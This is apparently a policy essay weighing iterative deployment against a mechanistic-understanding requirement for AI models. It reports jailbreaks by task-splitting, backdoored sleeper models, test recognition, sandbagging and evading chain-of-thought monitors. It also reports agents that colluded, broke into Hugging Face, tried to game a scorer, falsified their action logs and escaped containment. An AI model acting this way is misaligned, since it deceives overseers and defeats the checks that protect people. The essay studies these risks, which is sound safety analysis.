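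Belrose's figure seems high for a halt of a few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in well over 100 countries without governing any of them, and a similar body could watch large data centres and chip factories. Her fear becomes more reasonable the longer a halt lasts. If better chips and algorithms eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch those too.

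## Safety knowledge that comes from deployed systems

A rule that stopped new releases would also stop people from learning how new models behave in ordinary use. AI companies say this knowledge makes later models safer. Some of it can't be gained any other way, but developers would still gain much of it during a halt, because people would keep using existing models and developers could still test new ones in-house.

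### The argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing gradually more capable models and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) is an early argument for it. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI.

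The argument assumes that AI progresses continuously, a view OpenAI sets out in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, weaker systems would teach developers little, so it made sense to treat them with great caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which is good preparation for the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

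In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi calls OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions but disagrees with several of them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to its burden of proof, which he said favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A requirement for mechanistic understanding goes to the other extreme, since it would block a model that isn't understood even if there were no evidence of danger.

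### Rare failures and slow effects

The best argument for release is that everyday use reveals failures too rare for testers to find. Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Few laboratories would run that many, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in about seven hours. Somebody still has to notice the failure, which is difficult when the conversations are private.

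Anthropic's answer is a tool called Clio. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and another model checks the descriptions of the remaining groups for private information. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still get through, especially if several safeguards fail together, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract them.

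Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's story of being persecuted. It occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 cases daily.

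Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because different people may have started sending feedback. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a developer that relied on ratings could make the problem worse while believing it was improving the product. A short laboratory test would miss this kind of slow change. But Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time and usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so there is still little direct evidence about how months of use affect people.

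### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

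The rollout ran from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This episode only partly supports learning by release, because OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, yet none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI has since added such tests. But it probably couldn't have learned in a laboratory how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

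An understanding requirement would also have to specify whether an update counts as a new model. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year. If each update counted, the rule would have blocked the one in this episode, but it would also block updates that repair faults. If updates didn't count, a developer could change a model substantially after the regulator had approved it.

### Learning from real attackers

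Deployment shows how criminals actually misuse a model, which testers can only imagine beforehand. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it to a group it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got past its safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company.

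Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign while it banned accounts and warned the victims, then expanded its detection systems. It had already measured Claude's growing hacking ability and predicted that attackers would use it, but the speed of the change in practice stood out. Researchers could have discovered the trick of splitting up tasks in a laboratory, but not who would use it or against whom. Anthropic learned that from a real campaign in which organisations lost data.

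Larger samples can correct beliefs about attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that an attacker's technical sophistication is a less reliable sign of how dangerous they are than security experts had assumed.

Institutions can adapt by publishing such findings, but attackers adapt too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Time to adjust therefore makes society safer only if defenders adjust faster than attackers do.

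Anthropic says it releases models that can do this because defenders need the same abilities. The company used Claude heavily to investigate the espionage campaign. This argument concerns the benefits of AI, though, and it doesn't establish that defenders gain more from each new model than attackers do.

### What a halt on releases would take away

A halt wouldn't stop attackers from using the models already on sale. Apart from one case of illegal copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families. Stronger safeguards on those models may be part of the reason. Still, the company would have learned nearly all the same lessons without releasing Fable or Mythos.

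Developers can also get some of the safety knowledge that comes from deployment before they release a model. OpenAI takes the beginning of an old conversation, deletes the old model's last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. It then measures how often the new answers go wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations by comparing the predicted failure rates with those observed after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

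The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI found in those releases, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. It partly solves the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations, but correctly labelled nearly all of the traditional tests.

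Simulation can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it can't predict what people will ask once a model can do more. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public conversations that were two to three years old, and their predictions were still within a factor of about three on average. But for failures linked to AI agents, which hardly anyone was using when the conversations took place, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures.

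During a long halt, developers would have recent user conversations with old models but none with new ones. They also couldn't check their simulations' predictions against real use, so after a few years nobody would know whether the simulations were still accurate.

Outside researchers would be less affected, because they can study the internals of open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi whatever happens to commercial releases. These models are more useful for finding mechanisms than for finding rare failures, since nobody can monitor how people use the downloaded copies.

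Several of the most informative failures of 2026 came from testing, not public use. Before public release, limited use by a developer's own staff can reveal some of the problems that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using an unreleased model found failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access after improving the safeguards. The company calls this iterative deployment, but a rule that covered only public deployment would have allowed all of it.

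### Using stronger models to do the research

New models can also help with safety by doing research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model to behave better.

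The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and code, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

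(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the model's score before training, *s* is its score afterwards and 1 is perfect. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would get 0.5. The researchers combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, so a method that did well on two tests but achieved nothing on a third got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

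For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods, whereas the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the agents' best method was. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they trained on, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

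In a smaller experiment, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This gives some hope that each generation of models can help make the next one safe, although the score covered only the same ten problems.

The agents can only work on a problem that someone has already identified and can measure, which excludes failures that are unknown or too rare to test for. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could do more damage. Nobody has tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training.

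None of this explains how a model works, so it wouldn't satisfy an understanding requirement. But agents could probably do interpretability research in the same way when there is a score to improve, such as the number of planted flaws a tool finds. Complete reverse engineering would be harder to automate, because someone has to judge whether an explanation is correct and could miss an agent's mistakes.

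Developers could still use this route under a ban on public deployment, but a ban on training or internal use would close it to everyone for any model stronger than the existing ones. That could delay the science the rule requires, though nobody knows by how much, since Opus 4.8 and its contemporaries would still be available. A law could exempt safety research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does, but an agent that is good at retraining models to be honest may also be good at making them more capable.

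### When the first error can't be undone

Learning from mistakes worked for GPT-4o because the problem was obvious within days and OpenAI still had the old version. It would fail for a model that helped someone start an epidemic, since withdrawing the model wouldn't end the epidemic.

Supporters of release can reply that disasters usually follow smaller warnings. Suppose that small incidents happen *k* times as often as disasters with the same cause, and that a developer fixes the cause after *m* small incidents. If the incidents are independent, the chance that a disaster comes first is

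1 − (*k*/(*k* + 1))ᵐ

If there are 100 small incidents for every disaster, a developer that reacts to the first incident has about a 1% chance of a disaster happening before it reacts, and the chance rises to 9.5% if it waits for ten incidents. Under these assumptions, learning by release can be fairly safe, but only if the company acts on early signs. Companies don't always do this, as when OpenAI overrode its own testers in April 2025.

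The reply fails if there are no small incidents. If a model behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm, *k* would be zero and the first sign of trouble would be the disaster. This is the strongest reason to want evidence from inside a model before releasing it. But even a model that had passed an interpretability test would eventually have to face real users for the first time, and the test would reduce the risk of doing so without removing it.

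OpenAI accepts part of the objection. In its statement on safety, it says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools the AI developed. Smaller releases limit the damage from a mistake, but developers also learn less from them. If 1,000 trusted users each sent 100 messages a day, a failure that happens once in ten million messages would take 100 days on average to appear.

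## The risks of deploying systems that nobody understands

A developer that can't explain how its model works can still test it, monitor it and switch it off. In 2026 these methods caught some serious failures and missed others. How much a requirement to understand models would help depends on how much of the danger comes from not understanding them, rather than from ordinary problems such as poor security.

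### What opacity adds to the risk

If nobody knows why a model passes a test, nobody can predict where it will fail. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that models often succeed through shortcuts, patterns in the test data that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. In a 2018 study, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than another's, so recognizing the hospital probably improved the network's score. It did worse on images from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. The researchers found the problem by testing, without explaining how the network worked, but they had to guess that the hospital might matter.

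Deception makes a model's faults harder to catch through testing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked a model to misbehave taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe while keeping the flaw. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment isn't evidence that normal training produces it, but it shows why a developer can't be sure a fault is gone just because it has stopped appearing.

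Developers also can't list the dangerous things a model knows. Amodei notes that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, is to try it. Tests of dangerous skills can also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of hacking ability. A perfect score means the test was too easy to find the model's limit. On a newer test built from 20 recent software flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that the testers hadn't known about.

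### Models that recognise tests

Tests become less informative if a model can recognise them. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. In one set of safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations. The tests differed, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

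A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *b* when it thinks a situation is real, behaves perfectly when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. The testers will measure a rate of

(1 − *r*)*b*

If *r* is 41%, the true rate is about 1.7 times what they measure, which they could allow for. If *r* is 99%, the true rate is 100 times what they measure. The higher figure is plausible, since GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests in OpenAI's work on simulated deployment. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Apollo's figure could be too low. OpenAI accepts in its technical report on Astra that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

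Interpretability has already helped a little here. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved moderately more often. Testers who could only read the model's answers could not have suppressed them.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, as valuable but "fragile".

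Monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well on Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests and commit some acts of sabotage without being caught.

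OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to Forkast, monitors that look only at a model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This reflects a real drop in misbehaviour only if the monitors were equally good at catching both models. If misbehaviour happens at rate *b* and monitors catch a share *d* of it, the flag rate is *db*, which halves if either *b* or *d* halves. Astra probably does behave better, since the action monitors improved, but the flag count can't prove it.

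### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Mistakes in the test made some of the exercises impossible.

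The agents were not supposed to be able to contact one another, but about 1,200 found a way through software they shared and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their assignment and took part anyway, although at least one refused.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answer to any exercise, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI hadn't built in that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

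Three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse them. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report.

The investigators inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote, without tracing any circuits. The agents had discussed cheating for more than two days before the attack began. Better isolation, or a monitor that read their messages and raised an alarm, could have stopped the agents without anyone understanding the models' internal workings.

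However, the written record doesn't show why the models were willing to do this. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the root cause. Mechanistic interpretability could help with both. Without it, a developer can retrain the model and see the behaviour become rarer, but may not be able to tell whether the retraining removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it better.

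### Later incidents and the pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the July attack and moved resources to safety work. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. A monitoring system detected this, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

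That month the company also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, they took public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the incidents didn't appear to reveal any non-public information.

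During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

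In an earlier review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this when *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in The Straits Times. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

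OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition it could meet by repairing software and improving its monitoring. If it had promised to wait for a full explanation of its models, training would still be on hold. Anthropic's six-week delay had a similar purpose, although no incident prompted it. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

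### How likely is a catastrophe?

These incidents were alarming, but they did far less damage than the disasters people fear most. Estimates of how likely such a disaster is therefore rest mainly on judgement.

In AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked about the same outcomes caused specifically by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. This suggests that many of the answers depended on the wording.

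In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion barely reduced the gap.

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". This is the highest of these figures and the vaguest, since it has no date and could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. Belrose's 1% to 2% covers only a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

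All these numbers are weak evidence. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and because the models are opaque, forecasters lack some of the information they would most like to have. As Amodei observes, nobody can catch deceitful thoughts in a model as they occur, so people argue about deception from theory, which some find compelling and others laughable.

The estimates also depend on what people do. In his November essay, Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This view is compatible with his 25% estimate if he expects people to make some bad choices. But thezvi doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough, and complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

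Even a reliable estimate of a 25% risk of disaster wouldn't settle whether to require understanding before deployment, because it would include disasters that the requirement couldn't prevent and some caused by AI that companies never released.

### What understanding would and wouldn't cure

An understanding requirement would block new releases in the country that adopted it until a developer met the standard, so it would prevent all the risks of those releases, whatever their cause. Once a developer met the standard and released a model, the requirement would protect people only from dangers revealed by the developer's explanation of how the model works.

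Mechanistic understanding would help most with hidden motives. If a developer could show that nothing in a model produced deceptive statements to users, it would matter much less whether the model could tell when it was being tested. There is little evidence so far that hidden motives cause harm in practice. The agents in July tried to fool a scorer but described their aims plainly in their own reasoning. That may be changing, though the reporting is hard to check from outside. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios investigation, based on more than two dozen sources, that reported that the most advanced unreleased systems write deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

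Understanding a model would help less against misuse. Amodei hopes that researchers who could see inside a model could map its dangerous knowledge and systematically block every jailbreak. But attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software flaws, so a developer can't remove it without also hindering defenders. Understanding the model also wouldn't reveal what its user intends. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 divided their work into tasks that looked innocent, and each task might still have looked innocent to someone who understood every circuit in the model.

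Competition can lead a company to release a model it knows has faults. Some employees fear that their executives will put profit ahead of safety, according to Daily Sabah. A law requiring mechanistic understanding could restrain those executives, but so could a law based on a different test.

Of these causes, an understanding requirement would address poor containment the least. The July attack happened during a test and the September incident during research, so a rule on public deployment wouldn't have covered either. If OpenAI had understood the models, it might have foreseen how far they would go to get a good score, but that understanding wouldn't have isolated the agents from one another.

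How much risk understanding would remove depends on where the risk comes from. As an invented example, suppose that understanding removes 80% of the risk from hidden motives, 20% of the risk from misuse, and none of the rest. If hidden motives account for 40% of the total risk and misuse for 30%, understanding removes 38% of the total. If hidden motives account for only 10% and misuse for 60%, it removes 20%. The benefit should grow as models become better at deception, so today's incidents may understate how much understanding would help in ten years.

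### Can several weaker safeguards replace it?

Developers already combine several safeguards that don't require them to understand their models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's aims, and gives frontier models no live internet access at that stage. After release, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

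Monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm. OpenAI now has another AI model watch every frontier training run, and The Insider reports that the company can stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to. Noticing the problem would probably take longer. At the average rate of July's message board, the agents would have sent five or six messages in 35 seconds.

A safety case makes a developer write down the assumptions behind its tests, monitoring and containment, so others can challenge them. But people can write one to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved already assumed the aircraft was safe.

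The best argument for deploying AI without understanding it comes from a field called AI control. If the safeguards would hold even against a model trying to defeat them, a developer doesn't need to know the model's motives. Researchers can test the safeguards by instructing a model to attack them, as OpenAI did in September. But the test is only reliable if the model tries its best. Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and a model could hide its abilities by failing the practice attack on purpose.

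Several safeguards can be much safer than one, provided they fail for different reasons. Let *m* be the chance that each layer misses a dangerous action, *n* the number of layers, and *β* the share of each layer's failures that affect all the layers at once. Nuclear engineers use a formula like this for backup systems. The chance that the action gets past every layer is roughly

*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)ⁿ

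The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions.

| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the layers share even a tenth of their failures, going from three layers to five adds almost no protection. A very capable model might defeat them all at once, because the skills it needs to recognise a test would also help it mislead a monitor and find a flaw in its containment. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expects many existing schemes to stop working once models are smart enough to trick people.

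The incidents of 2026 are evidence both for and against relying on layers of safeguards. In July the same group of agents got around their isolation, tried to fool the scorer and tampered with their own records. In September containment failed but monitoring worked, which is the reason to have several layers. For current models, several layers can probably substitute for understanding in many uses, especially where a developer can shut the system down and repair the damage. That argument is much less convincing for a system that could cause an irreversible disaster and is better at deceiving its overseers than they are at detecting deception.

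Interpretability could be most useful as one of the layers. A probe that reads a model's internal activity might still work when the written reasoning is misleading, which would lower *β*. Nanda values unreliable tools for much the same reason. ITPro reports that OpenAI has arranged for Goodfire to analyse its models during training, although mainly for the benefit of its own researchers.

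## Weighing the length of a delay against the risk it removes

A delay can hold back treatments that would have saved people, but it can also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. The simplest comparison is between the share of people alive today who would die because of the delay and the share who would die in the catastrophe.

### Counting only people alive today

In 2025, 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died, according to the UN-based figures in Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023). That is a death rate of about 0.77% a year. Let *d* be that rate, *a* the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent, and *T* the delay in years. Compared with a world that had the AI from the start, the delay reduces the number of survivors by a share of

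1 − (1 − *ad*)ᵀ

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay costs 3.8% of the people now alive, and a 50-year delay costs 17.5%. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by the same number of percentage points. (The threshold is slightly lower if some risk remains afterwards.)

These thresholds are high compared with some estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Even if waiting removed the whole risk, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify a delay of only about one year, and the AI researchers' median of 5% would justify about 13 years.

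But preventing half of all deaths is a lot to expect of AI. If it prevented a tenth, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of less than 0.8% of people. The formula also assumes that the rule delays all of AI's medical benefits, but a rule on release would not apply to specialised medical software.

Assuming a constant death rate of 0.77% a year understates how many of today's people would die during a long delay. It implies that only 32% would be dead in 50 years, but about half are already over 30 and would be over 80 by then.

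Displacement raises the threshold if less careful developers build similar systems and bring back some of the risk that the rule removes. If they bring back half, the rule would have to remove twice as much risk to break even, or 7.6 percentage points for a ten-year delay. This assumes that their systems have no benefits. If a foreign company's model also helped to cure diseases, the delay would cause fewer deaths, and the threshold might not rise at all.

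Counting years of life instead of lives can make waiting look much less harmful. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill the young. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that the average person has about 40 years left. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, a death caused by the delay would count for a quarter as much as a death in the catastrophe.

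That discount no longer applies if AI can reverse ageing, because an 80-year-old who died just before the treatment became available would lose as much as a child would. AI would then also prevent nearly all deaths rather than half.

| What one assumes | Risk a 10-year delay must remove | Risk a 50-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of deaths, counting lives | 3.8 points | 17.5 points |
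| The same, with half of the reduction displaced | 7.6 points | 35 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths, counting life-years at ten per person saved | 0.9 points | 4.4 points |
| AI prevents nearly all deaths by reversing ageing | 7.4 points | 32 points |

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom starts from the last of these assumptions. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it as long as

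(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live another

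(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁

years. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the length of life afterwards. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately if this is negative.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
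|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The first row is the most relevant to an understanding requirement. If research makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, and people keep dying in the meantime. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. In the model, a long wait is best only when the risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor close to zero.

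However, Bostrom's death rate makes the waits in his model too short. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but people currently die at a rate of only 0.77% a year. Using that rate lengthens the 9.4-year wait in the table to about 20 years, or somewhat less after accounting for people getting older.

The results also change if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3%, meaning that each year counts 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none. If the risk doesn't fall, never launching is best in the model. Discounting instead favors launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the better years.

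The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less a year after that. This justifies a pause of 1.3 years whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a requirement for mechanistic understanding held back development from today, much of the delay would come before the period when safety research is fastest.

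Bostrom thinks a rule that allows deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban. But he doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough, and he worries that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban". He prefers a pause in which a leading developer gives up its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

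He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Risking lives for wealth and for longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow at *g* = 10% a year but carries a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it.

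Let *u*(*c*) be utility, a measure of how well off someone is with consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) the extra utility from a little more consumption. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* but puts every life at risk with probability *δ*, so people should stop when

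*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

If *δ* is 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This ratio, *v*, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar adds less to their lives. It rises faster when the curvature of utility, *γ*, is higher, because the value of an extra dollar then falls more quickly as people get richer.

| Curvature *γ* | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
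|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If *δ* is 2%, the ratio *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so people should switch the AI off at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both values of *δ*, so the results show how sharply the recommendation can change when an estimate doubles, not how dangerous AI is.

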